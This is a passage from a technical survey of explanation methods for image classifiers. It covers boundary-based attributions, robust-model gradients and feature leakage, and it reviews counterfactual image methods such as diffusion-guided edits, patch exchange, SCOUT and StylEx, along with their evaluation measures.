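Such a small change can have this effect because it adds up over many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the derivative of d with respect to each value is 0.001 in size, changing one value by 0.01 changes d by only 0.00001, but changing all of them by 0.01, each in the right direction, changes d by about 1.5. That would be more than enough to change the classification from spoonbill to flamingo. Because the effect is spread over the whole image, a heatmap of such a gradient may have no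 bright region.

### Attributions taken at the boundary

If the gradient at the photograph describes only how the classifier behaves near that photograph, one could compute it at the decision boundary instead. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) proposed two ways to do this in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. Finding the exact closest image with a different label is impractical, so both methods run several adversarial searches and keep the closest such image they find, x′. One method takes the gradient of P's logit at x′. The other, Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, uses x′ as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, so the user doesn't have to choose between a black, white or blurred image.

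In the running example, x′ is essentially the tie at (2, 1.2, 0.4). The gradient of the spoonbill's logit there is (1, 0.5, 1.5), the same as at the photograph, and it still includes the body, which both birds share. The boundary's normal is the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so this gradient isn't the normal. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients multiplies it by the change from x′ to the photograph, (0, −0.2, 0.6), and gets 0 for the body, −0.1 for the legs and 0.9 for the bill. The body gets 0 because reaching the flamingo didn't require changing it. The legs get the wrong sign for a contrast, because their weakness lowers the spoonbill's logit by 0.1 and the flamingo's by 0.2, which favours the spoonbill. Applying the method to the logit difference gives 0, 0.1 and 0.9, which add up to the gap of 1.

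Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the share of each heatmap that fell inside a box around the object, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist adversarial changes.

| Method | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 |
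| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Taking the plain gradient at the boundary instead of at the input did not improve the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient from one piece of the boundary is not enough, and that the path method helps by collecting gradients from several pieces. On another of their measures, the share of positive values inside the box, the path method scored 0.87 on the ordinary network, compared with 0.51 for Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to the choice of baseline. An adversarial search lowers P's score by moving against the gradient, so multiplying the reverse movement by the gradient gives mostly positive values, both inside and outside the box.

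The plain gradient of the robust network did better than any method on the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to robust networks having smoother boundaries. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at the photograph differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λ times the distance between the photograph and the boundary. The measured difference between the two gradients was 8.48 in the ordinary ImageNet network and 0.41 in the robust one. But Wang and colleagues didn't scale the gradients to the same length, and robust training also makes gradients shorter, so some of the decrease may be due to that alone.

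### Which directions the network uses

The distance to the decision boundary can also be measured in one direction at a time. In the running example, weakening the bill alone by 0.67 brings the flamingo to the boundary, as does strengthening the legs alone by 2. Changing the body alone never does. A short distance, or margin, therefore marks a direction that the network uses to tell the classes apart.

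Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), using artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the two classes. They ran DeepFool with its movements restricted to chosen directions. The median margin was 2.5 along the useful dimension, 12.4 when the search could use all the other dimensions together, and 102 when it could use only three random directions that excluded the useful one.

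No one knows in advance which directions are useful for classifying real photographs, so researchers divided images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry fine texture. Networks trained on ImageNet and on handwritten digits had short margins to the decision boundary at low frequencies and long ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests that the network also used fine texture.

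Two experiments support the view that these margins reflect the training data. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the network, the pattern of margins largely swapped too, so the architecture can't be the only cause of the pattern. They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10. A network trained on the filtered images became insensitive to fine texture and lost only about 3 per cent in accuracy on the original images. A network trained on the original images classified just 27.45 per cent of the filtered ones correctly, so it had come to depend on texture that it could have done almost as well without.

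The method's results depend on which directions are tested. Random directions hide the differences in margin, because each one contains a little of every useful feature. A large margin along a direction also doesn't prove that the direction holds no useful information, since the network may not have learned to use it.

### Gradients of robust classifiers

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the altered image:

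minimise over θ: the average of max L(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ no larger than a limit ε.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that adversarial training has a side effect on loss gradients. They looked like noise in ordinary networks but followed edges and other features a person would notice in adversarially trained ones. Changing an image along a robust network's gradient for many steps makes visible features of another class appear, which is useful for producing convincing altered images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that such claims are based mostly on pictures.

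One explanation is that ordinary networks use real patterns that people can't see. Suppose two classes differ in two features. The first feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1 in each. The second averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.01. If the values follow bell curves, the best linear classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20. The fainter second feature dominates this classifier's gradient because it is so reliable, but an adversary can erase the difference between its averages by shifting it by 0.2 in each class.

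*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses a case of this type. As the adversary becomes stronger, training acts increasingly as if both variances were equal, so the weights in this example would move towards 1 and 0.2. The gradient then points from the average of one class towards the average of the other, so it is more likely to look like something recognisable. On this account, the "noise" in an ordinary heatmap partly shows what the network actually uses. The texture that CIFAR-10 networks rely on is a plausible example.

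Srinivas and Fleuret read the logit gradient as pointing towards more typical images of a class. They conjectured, but did not test, that adversarial training works much like their own extra training term, since both restrict how sharply the network's output can change near a training image. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers the more geometric conjecture that the decision boundary of a normally trained network tilts away from the directions in which real images vary, and that adversarial training reduces this tilt. It also found that networks with clearer gradients tended to be less accurate.

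### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the geometric idea measurable. Almost every grid of pixels is meaningless static, and real photographs occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all grids. Some small changes to a photograph, such as turning a bird's head slightly, stay on the surface, and others leave it. A network is off-manifold robust if changes that leave the surface affect its output relatively little.

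For very small random changes, this is equivalent to saying that the gradient lies along the surface. Random noise u changes the output f by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this change is proportional to ‖∇f‖². The off-surface part of the noise contributes in proportion to the square of the gradient's off-surface part. If the gradient is (3, 4) and real images vary only along the first axis, the off-surface share is 16/25, or 0.64, of both the average squared change in output and the squared length of the gradient. The result therefore nearly restates the claim about the gradient, and the substantive part of the account is why training should make this share small.

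Srinivas and colleagues argue that a penalty on sensitivity applies equally in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to classify its training images. It needs none off the surface, so it can lose that sensitivity without classifying them less accurately. This explanation predicts that a mild penalty will remove only off-surface sensitivity, and that a severe one will also reduce accuracy.

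They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using three kinds of robust training at many strengths and a separate network to estimate the surface. With little or no penalty, the networks were more sensitive off the surface than along it. As the penalty grew, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it hardly changed. With still stronger penalties, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which changes make a picture more realistic. The gradients were most similar at intermediate strengths.

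This peak is good evidence for the account, because we wouldn't expect it if more robustness simply gave better gradients. But the account is compatible with the explanation based on faint but dependable features. A network that estimates the surface from a compressed copy of each image may lose faint texture, and the measurement would then count that texture as off the surface even where it helps to predict the class. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. They also say the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

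An ideal classifier would use the exact probability of each image within each class. If the background varies independently of the label, its probability is the same factor for every class and cancels, so the ideal classifier's gradient is provably zero there and highlights only the object. This condition often fails. If spoonbills usually stand in water and the other birds don't, the water is also evidence for the label, and even the ideal classifier's gradient would include it.

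### Highlighting features from other images

People usually take a large gradient at a pixel to mean that the network relied on that pixel, whether or not the network is robust. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient size, then made one version of the dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept the same number of bottom-ranked pixels. They trained a new network on each version. If the assumption holds, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

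For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest whenever less than 40 per cent of the pixels were kept. Robust networks showed the expected order, and showed it more strongly when they were trained against larger changes. Results for simpler ordinary networks varied. The assumption held for one that read house numbers, but for pictures of clothing the ranking was no better than a random one. A new network may use pixels that the original ignored, so these results are more direct evidence of where the information is than of what the original network used.

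Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew what part of each image determines its class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. The trained networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

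The other training images appear to be the cause. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the top block. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the heatmap for one image marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They also proved that it can occur in a simplified setting, for a very wide network with one hidden layer. If there are ten blocks and the signal can appear in any of the first five, the gradient is equally large in all five, wherever the signal is, and zero in the rest.

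The derivative is still correct in such cases, because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and a network that has to recognise a digit in either position must stay sensitive to both. Gradient times input would not reliably remove the square pattern from the heatmap, because some of the pattern's pixels are nonzero.

### From one image to the whole network

Gradients from many images can also describe what a network has learned overall. Simply averaging them loses information, because positive and negative values cancel. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this by multiplying every pair of derivatives before averaging:

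M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ, summed over n training images.

Entry (i, j) of this table is the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to inputs i and j. Each diagonal entry is therefore an average squared derivative, which shows how strongly the output depends on that input, regardless of sign. The other entries show which inputs act together.

A small ReLU network can compute f(x) = 2x₁ + |x₂|. The gradient of f is (2, 1) at an image with x₂ = 1 and (2, −1) at an image with x₂ = −1.

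| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| Square for x₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Square for x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the two | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The average gradient suggests that the network ignores x₂, but its value in the AGOP is 1. The zero in the last row shows that the two inputs have no consistent joint direction. If both gradients had been (2, 1), that entry would have been 2, and the table would have shown the combination 2x₁ + x₂.

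Interest in the AGOP comes from 2024 work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on how networks learn features. Their neural feature ansatz (an assumed form for a solution) is that, for a layer with weights W, the table WᵀW aligns with the AGOP taken at that layer's inputs. WᵀW shows how strongly the layer responds to each input and pair of inputs. For a single linear output f(x) = w · x, both tables equal wwᵀ because every gradient is w. In a deep network, the ansatz implies that training strengthens a layer's response to the input directions that most affect the output.

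Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, asked whether the diagonal of M also makes a good heatmap. AGOP-Global uses the diagonal itself as the heatmap, so the map is the same for every image. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the size of each pixel's gradient by the square root of its diagonal entry, scaled so that the largest is 1. The weighting is meant to suppress pixels whose gradient is large in one image but rarely in others.

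The main test used 8-by-8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determined the class. The last column of the table comes from a harder test, in which a ResNet-18 classified rendered scenes by whether metal or rubber objects dominated. Each score is the area where the heatmap and the relevant pixels overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| Method | Shape in a fixed place, added to the background | Shape in a fixed place, multiplied with it | Shape moved and rotated | Rendered scenes |
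|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 |
| AGOP-Weighted | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.129 |
| AGOP-Global | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.149 |

The AGOP versions did best when the shape was always in the same place. When its position varied, AGOP-Global was barely better than chance and Integrated Gradients did far better. In another task, where the class depended on an exclusive-or of pixel values, every method failed.

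On the rendered scenes, SmoothGrad did best, AGOP-Weighted only matched a random map, and Integrated Gradients scored below the random map. Removing the pixels that AGOP-Weighted ranked highest had almost the same effect as removing random ones, with scores of 0.480 and 0.479. Katakam still concludes that the findings carry over to these scenes, where AGOP-Weighted beat Integrated Gradients by 18 per cent. The results on the small pictures came from a network with just 234 parameters, and the scenes were probably only 64 by 64 pixels, so neither test provides much evidence about ordinary photographs.

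The method also differentiates the predicted class's logit, so its gradient can be affected by an arbitrary shift shared by all logits. Differentiating the difference between two logits would avoid this.

Feature leakage is harder to remove. In the two-block images of Shah and colleagues, the digit appears equally often at the top and bottom, so the training average should be about equally large in both halves. Weighting a leaky gradient by that average would leave the irrelevant block highlighted.

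## Changing the image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is an altered photograph that the network assigns to Q. It gives the user something to look at, whereas the distance to the decision boundary is a single number and the gradient used to compute that distance is only a direction.

### A loss and a penalty

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who could use them without understanding the model. Their method keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for an input x′ that minimises

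λ × (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the network's score, t is the score the user wants to see, and d measures the distance from the original input x. The first term falls as the prediction approaches the target, and the second keeps the change small. A program takes gradient steps on x′ and raises λ until the score is close enough to t. For a classifier, a loss with Q as the label can replace the squared error.

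To simplify the arithmetic in the running example, let the loss be the spoonbill logit minus the flamingo logit, and let the penalty be half the squared distance. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pooled values for body, legs and bill is (0, −0.5, 1.5), so the steps converge where those values have changed by λ × (0, 0.5, −1.5).

| λ | Body, legs, bill | Spoonbill logit minus flamingo logit | Probability of flamingo |
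|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 2, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 2, 1.2, 0.4 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 2, 1.3, 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.57 |

A contrast map shows which bird the bill and the legs each support. The last row adds amounts, showing that the network would call the bird a flamingo if the bill response fell by 0.9 and the leg response rose by 0.3. This result has been tested, because the network has classified the new input. The search can also reveal a missing feature, which a contrast map can't mark. If water hides the legs, the search still raises their response, from 0 to 0.3 at the tie.

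The answer depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, which favours changing few features. If all three features vary equally, the shortest way to reach the tie is to lower the bill alone by 0.67, whereas the changes in the table add up to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If leg responses varied more than three times as much as bill responses, changing only the legs would be shorter still.

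A feature can matter to a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The pink body contributes half of the spoonbill's logit, yet it never changes in the table. Wachter and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a network predicts law students' grades. Some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which shows that their predictions depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but that is no evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions. Wachter and colleagues recommend starting the search from several random points and showing the user a varied set of results.

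### Why the change is usually invisible

Applied to pixels, the same procedure usually returns an image that looks identical to the original, because many tiny changes add up to change the prediction. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool's adversarial examples are counterfactuals. Such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so the team concludes that a counterfactual has to be a possible image as well as close to the original.

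Researchers have tried to ensure this by using the gradients of a robust classifier, by restricting the search to images that a generative model can produce, and by copying regions from a real image of class Q.

Robust gradients are the simplest remedy, since following them changes the image in ways a person can see. Sparse visual counterfactual explanations (SVCE), a method that uses these gradients, raises the probability of Q while keeping the total change below a fixed limit. But SVCE explains only robust classifiers, so an image it alters for a robust network doesn't explain an ordinary network such as ConvNeXt. Robust classifiers are also less accurate. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9 per cent for a robust ResNet-50 and 87.8 per cent for ConvNeXt.

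### Steering an image generator with the classifier

Early generative methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs) or variational autoencoders to edit a compressed code of the image. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), GANs are often unstable to train and autoencoders tend to produce blurry pictures, so diffusion models have become the standard.

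A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with random noise ε,

x(t) = √r(t) × x₀ + √(1 − r(t)) × ε,

where r(t) falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and the model learns to predict ε. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step then produces a new image.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, steer this process with the classifier they want to explain. They add noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200, which leaves its rough layout intact, and then remove the noise. At each denoising step, the program solves the equation above for x₀ to estimate the clean image, and gives the classifier that estimate because the classifier was not trained on noisy images. It computes the gradients of ln p(Q) and of the distance from the original photograph, and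 scales each to length 1. It then shifts the next denoising step by 0.1 times the first gradient minus 0.15 times the second. Because of the scaling, the same two settings work for different images and networks.

When Väth and colleagues left out the clean estimate, the share of ConvNeXt's altered images that reached the target class fell from 0.95 to 0.37.

With an ordinary classifier, the result can still be an adversarial example. After a barely visible change to a picture of a ladybird, one transformer classified it as "weevil" with a probability of 0.99. Augustin and colleagues therefore also use the gradient of a second, robust network, in a method they call cone projection. If the robust network's gradient is within 30 degrees of the explained network's gradient, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise, the method rotates it toward the explained network's gradient until the angle is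 30 degrees. The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so a small step still raises ln p(Q) at no less than 87 per cent of the fastest possible rate.

They compared their method with SVCE and with Blended Diffusion, an image editor they adapted for the comparison. In the table, LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in a pretrained network. FID compares the activations of a set of altered images with those of real ones. Lower is better for both. The last three rows come from a study with 20 viewers.

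| Measure | Augustin and colleagues | SVCE | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of Q | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.825 |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Changes judged meaningful | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Image judged realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Changes judged subtle | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

SVCE can explain only robust networks, so all these images explain a robust network and the comparison doesn't test cone projection. The viewers found Blended Diffusion's images the most realistic, although their FID was the worst. Augustin and colleagues explain that viewers could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class.

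DiME, one of two related methods developed by Jeanneret and colleagues, also steers the denoising with the classifier's gradients (*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, 2022). *FiRe* (2026) explains that DiME is slow because it has to run a further series of denoising steps from each noisy image to give the classifier a clean one.

In ACE, from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), the diffusion model acts as a filter. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes a search for an adversarial change in which the diffusion model adds a moderate amount of noise to the altered image and removes it again before the image reaches the classifier. This erases fine, unnatural patterns, so only changes that remain after filtering can lower the loss. Finally, the diffusion model smooths the transitions between the original and altered areas. ACE can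 explain an ordinary classifier without the help of a robust model.

### Borrowing regions from a real image

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) work without a generator in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Their program takes the photograph and a real picture that the network assigns to Q, and runs both through the convolutional layers. It tries replacing each cell in the photograph's activation maps with each cell from the other picture's, keeps the swap that raises ln p(Q) the most, and repeats the search until the label changes. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first round takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials.

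In the running example, suppose a flamingo photograph has a body response of 4 in each top cell and a leg response of 4 in each bottom cell. The best of the 16 possible swaps replaces the spoonbill's bill with legs. The pooled values become (2, 2, 0), and the flamingo's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.67. A real bird can't have legs in place of its head, but the averaging step ignores position. One published example has the same fault, with one bird's long legs replacing another bird's head.

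On CUB-200, the label changed after an average of 7.4 swaps when Q was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one. On handwritten digits, the average was 2.67. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97 per cent of the time, but the two matched regions showed the same body part only 20 per cent of the time. The first cell selected in the photograph depended more on the choice of Q than on the choice of picture. It was the same 78 per cent of the time for different pictures of one species, and 42 per cent of the time for different species.

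Goyal and colleagues argue that the method is faithful by design because it uses the network's own features. It doesn't invent features, but it swaps them in the activation maps, and there may be no photograph that would produce the new combination. The pasted pictures in the paper are only illustrations of the swap.

They also tested whether the explanations help people learn. In short sessions, 26 graduate students learned to tell two species apart, with feedback after each mistake. Their accuracy on later pictures was 78.8 per cent when the feedback showed matched regions, 74.3 with Grad-CAM and 71.1 when they were told only that they were wrong. The advantage over Grad-CAM was significant only at a confidence level of 51 per cent, far below the usual 95, so it could easily be due to chance.

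The method in *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) requires the two swapped regions to show the same part of the object, and searches several pictures of Q at once. The paper reports that its explanations are 27 per cent more consistent in meaning than a competing method's and about ten times faster to compute.

### Two matched heatmaps

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, keep the idea of pairing the photograph with a real picture of Q but drop the swap. Their method makes one heatmap for each picture and alters neither, so in the terms used here it is a contrastive explanation, although its inventors call it counterfactual. Each map is a product of three others:

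heat = map of P × (highest value in the map of Q − map of Q) × map of confidence.

The product is large only where the evidence supports P, does not support Q and makes the network confident. To measure confidence, Wang and Vasconcelos tried the largest class probability, a score based on how evenly the probabilities are spread, and an "easiness" score from a separate network. The easiness score worked best.

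In the running example, the logit map for the spoonbill is 6, 4, 0 and 6. Subtracting the flamingo map from its highest value of 8 gives 8, 4, 8 and 0. The product is 48, 16, 0 and 0, so the pink body in the top right still has a third as much heat as the bill. Multiplying by a map of the largest probability reduces the body's heat to less than 3 per cent of the bill's. For the flamingo photograph, the program swaps the two classes and highlights the legs. The user sees the spoonbill's bill beside the flamingo's legs, the features that distinguish the two birds.

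Wang and Vasconcelos compared the method with patch exchange on CUB-200, where annotations give the position and attributes of each body part. They took Q from a smaller network's prediction to imitate a knowledgeable user. The column on matching parts measures the extent to which the regions in the two pictures show the same parts.

| Network | Method | Precision | Matching parts | Images per second |
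|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Patch exchange | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| VGG-16 | SCOUT | 0.64 | 0.14 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Patch exchange | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-50 | SCOUT | 0.60 | 0.15 | 78.5 |

SCOUT's clearest advantage is speed, since it needs a few backward passes instead of a search. The speed difference is largest on VGG-16 because the comparison used a 14-by-14 grid of cells, which allows 38,416 swaps. Recall was at most 0.16 for either method, partly because each region covered a single cell.

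Wang and Vasconcelos also ran a teaching experiment with two warbler species that can't be told apart by colour alone. Before the lesson, every student answered "Don't know". After seeing ten pairs of pictures with the SCOUT regions lit and the rest darkened, students identified 95 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Students who saw whole pictures reached 77 per cent, and those who saw random regions reached 60 per cent. However, the experiment covered only one pair of species, and a region can be useful for teaching without being the one that determined the network's output.

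### Attributes that recur across images

A change that alters a classifier's prediction for one image may not do so for others. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with StylEx, a method that looks for attributes that affect the classifier's output across many images. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Many of these coordinates each control a single visible attribute, such as pupil size.

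An ordinary generator may fail to capture the details that a classifier depends on, so Lang and colleagues train a new generator for each classifier. An encoder turns a photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from that code and the classifier's output. The training loss penalises unrealistic pictures, differences between the original photograph and the rebuilt one, and differences between the classifier's outputs for the two.

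A search program called AttFind then shifts each coordinate up and down on a set of images outside class Q and records how much Q's logit changes. It picks the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images on which that effect was large enough, and repeats the search on the rest. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose label changed after altering at most ten attributes.

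| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0% | 100% |

Involving the classifier matters most where the signs are subtle. Without the classifier, the generator for eye disease produced only healthy retinas, so no attribute could change the label. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that the program needed 40 attributes to change 94 per cent of the labels.

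People could recognise the attributes. Given two examples of a change, they picked out a third 92 to 98 per cent of the time. Every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the age classifier's top attribute. Lang and colleagues stress that such an attribute describes the classifier, not the world, so it may reveal a bias. Augustin and colleagues object that retraining a generator for every classifier takes too much computation to be practical, and that StylEx has not been shown to work on ImageNet, where different classes need different attributes.

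### Measures of quality and their conflicts

Researchers judge altered images by several measures:

- **Flip rate:** the share that the explained network assigns to Q.
- **Closeness:** the distance from the original, either in pixel values or in LPIPS.
- **Realism:** usually FID.
- **Sparsity:** how few pixels or attributes changed.
- **Diversity:** how much several altered versions of one photograph differ from each other.

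No image can do best on all of these criteria. Adversarial examples have high flip rates and stay close to the original, but they show the user nothing. Augustin and colleagues' images were more realistic than SVCE's but further from the originals. A diverse set must include images other than the closest one. An unaltered photograph is perfectly realistic, so a method can also improve its FID by changing nothing, and Augustin and colleagues had to design their comparison to account for this.

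Sparsity tests can penalise a correct explanation. If a network has learned to associate flamingos with water, an accurate counterfactual may have to change both the bird and its surroundings, which counts as two changes. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that the usual sparsity test conflicts with detecting such false associations, and propose a different measure, Correlation Difference.

Väth and colleagues applied the method of Augustin and colleagues to seven networks, including one with random weights, and generated 92,400 images in all. They also measured whether other networks, trained on the same data, assign the altered image to Q. If only the explained network does, the image is probably an adversarial example. The table covers targets chosen to resemble the original class, such as a leopard for a cheetah. Ranges show the lowest and highest acceptance by the other networks.

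| Network explained | Flip rate | Accepted by other networks | Accepted without the robust helper | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | practically unchanged | 0.38 | 1.87 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.01–0.20 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Swin transformer | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.01–0.28 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Random weights | 0 | 0.14–0.23 | 0–0.04 | 0.26 | 1.18 |

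The random network has the best closeness and a better FID than the robust one, but none of its images reached the target class. Closeness and realism scores are therefore of little use without the flip rate. When the target was unlike the original, such as a landscape when the original showed an animal, the other networks accepted the changed images even less often, whichever network was being explained.

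### What the generator adds or hides

The last row of the table also supports the main objection to generative counterfactuals. A network with random weights has learned nothing about leopards, yet the other networks classified roughly a fifth of its altered images as the target class. Almost none were classified that way without the robust helper, so the helper had supplied the change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) notes that when the gradients of the explained classifier and the helper differ strongly, the altered image mainly follows the helper's.

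Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every image that the explained network doesn't assign to Q. This would remove all the random network's images, but it wouldn't solve the problem for ConvNeXt. Its flip rate is 0.95 with the helper and 0.83 without it, so changing its prediction rarely required the visible changes that worked on the other networks. They also suggest that low acceptance should count against the classifier and not the method, because it shows that the classifier relies on features that don't define the class. By the same reasoning, a helper that raises acceptance may hide this weakness from the user.

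The diffusion model can also add changes of its own. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) found that guidance from an ordinary classifier's gradients added only barely visible lesions to healthy eyes, but the diffusion model still removed lesions from diseased eyes under the same weak guidance. A user who saw a lesion disappear couldn't tell how much of the change came from the classifier.

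The opposite error, hiding a change that the classifier needed, is harder to detect. ACE's filter removes fine patterns because they look unnatural, but an ordinary network may depend on fine texture. ACE's altered images would then show a larger, more natural change that also flips the prediction, and the user would never see the texture.

Some methods partly address this. Augustin and colleagues use a diffusion model trained without class labels, so knowledge of the classes can enter only through the explained network and the helper. StylEx makes the generator reproduce whatever affects the classifier's output. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) allows changes only inside a region chosen beforehand, because when edits are scattered over the whole image, a viewer can pick out the ones that confirm an existing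 belief. If the label then flips, something that changed in that region was enough to cause it, though the generator may have changed more than was necessary. Undoing the visible changes one at a time and rerunning the network would show which ones were needed to flip the label.

An altered image can look realistic without being evidence about a classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) alter medical images without using a classifier. They separate what two groups of images, such as those of patients and healthy people, have in common from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. They report better images than existing methods on three medical datasets. They also consider it an advantage that their method is independent of classifier biases, but an image meant to explain a classifier should show those biases too.

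### Methods since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to make the edits faster and more local. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts DiME's changes to the regions that matter to the decision, and adapts these regions during the process. It needs no training. Guo and colleagues report that it runs more than 30 times as fast as their baseline, with results comparable to or better than those of the best existing methods on five datasets. *CounterFlow* (2026) replaces diffusion with flow matching, in which a network learns to transform one image smoothly into another, but its experiments cover only handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

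*FiRe* excludes some recent methods from its comparison because they use text prompts or extra supervision in addition to the classifier being explained. Claims of progress therefore apply only within groups of similar methods, each with its own datasets and baselines, and these results can't be combined into a single ranking.

### Heatmap or altered image

A contrastive heatmap is enough when P and Q differ in a visible, localized part and the viewer knows both classes. For example, an ornithologist who sees a spoonbill's bill highlighted doesn't need an edited picture of the bird with a flamingo's bill. The heatmap takes one backward pass and can't introduce anything that wasn't in the photograph. If the viewer doesn't know Q, a matched pair of real pictures, as in SCOUT, may be better.

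Generating an altered image is worth the extra computation when the difference has no single location (as with colour or overall size), when a feature is missing from the photograph, or when the user needs to know how large a change would alter the label. These cases are common in audits of medical classifiers. The two methods can also be combined by using a heatmap to choose a region, then editing only that region to test whether changing it is enough to change the prediction.

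## Using weight gradients to detect what a network has not learned

A counterfactual image shows how a photograph would have to change for the network to assign it to another class. We can also ask how the network would have to change to fit the unchanged photograph. If that change is large or unusual, the photograph may contain something the network never learned.

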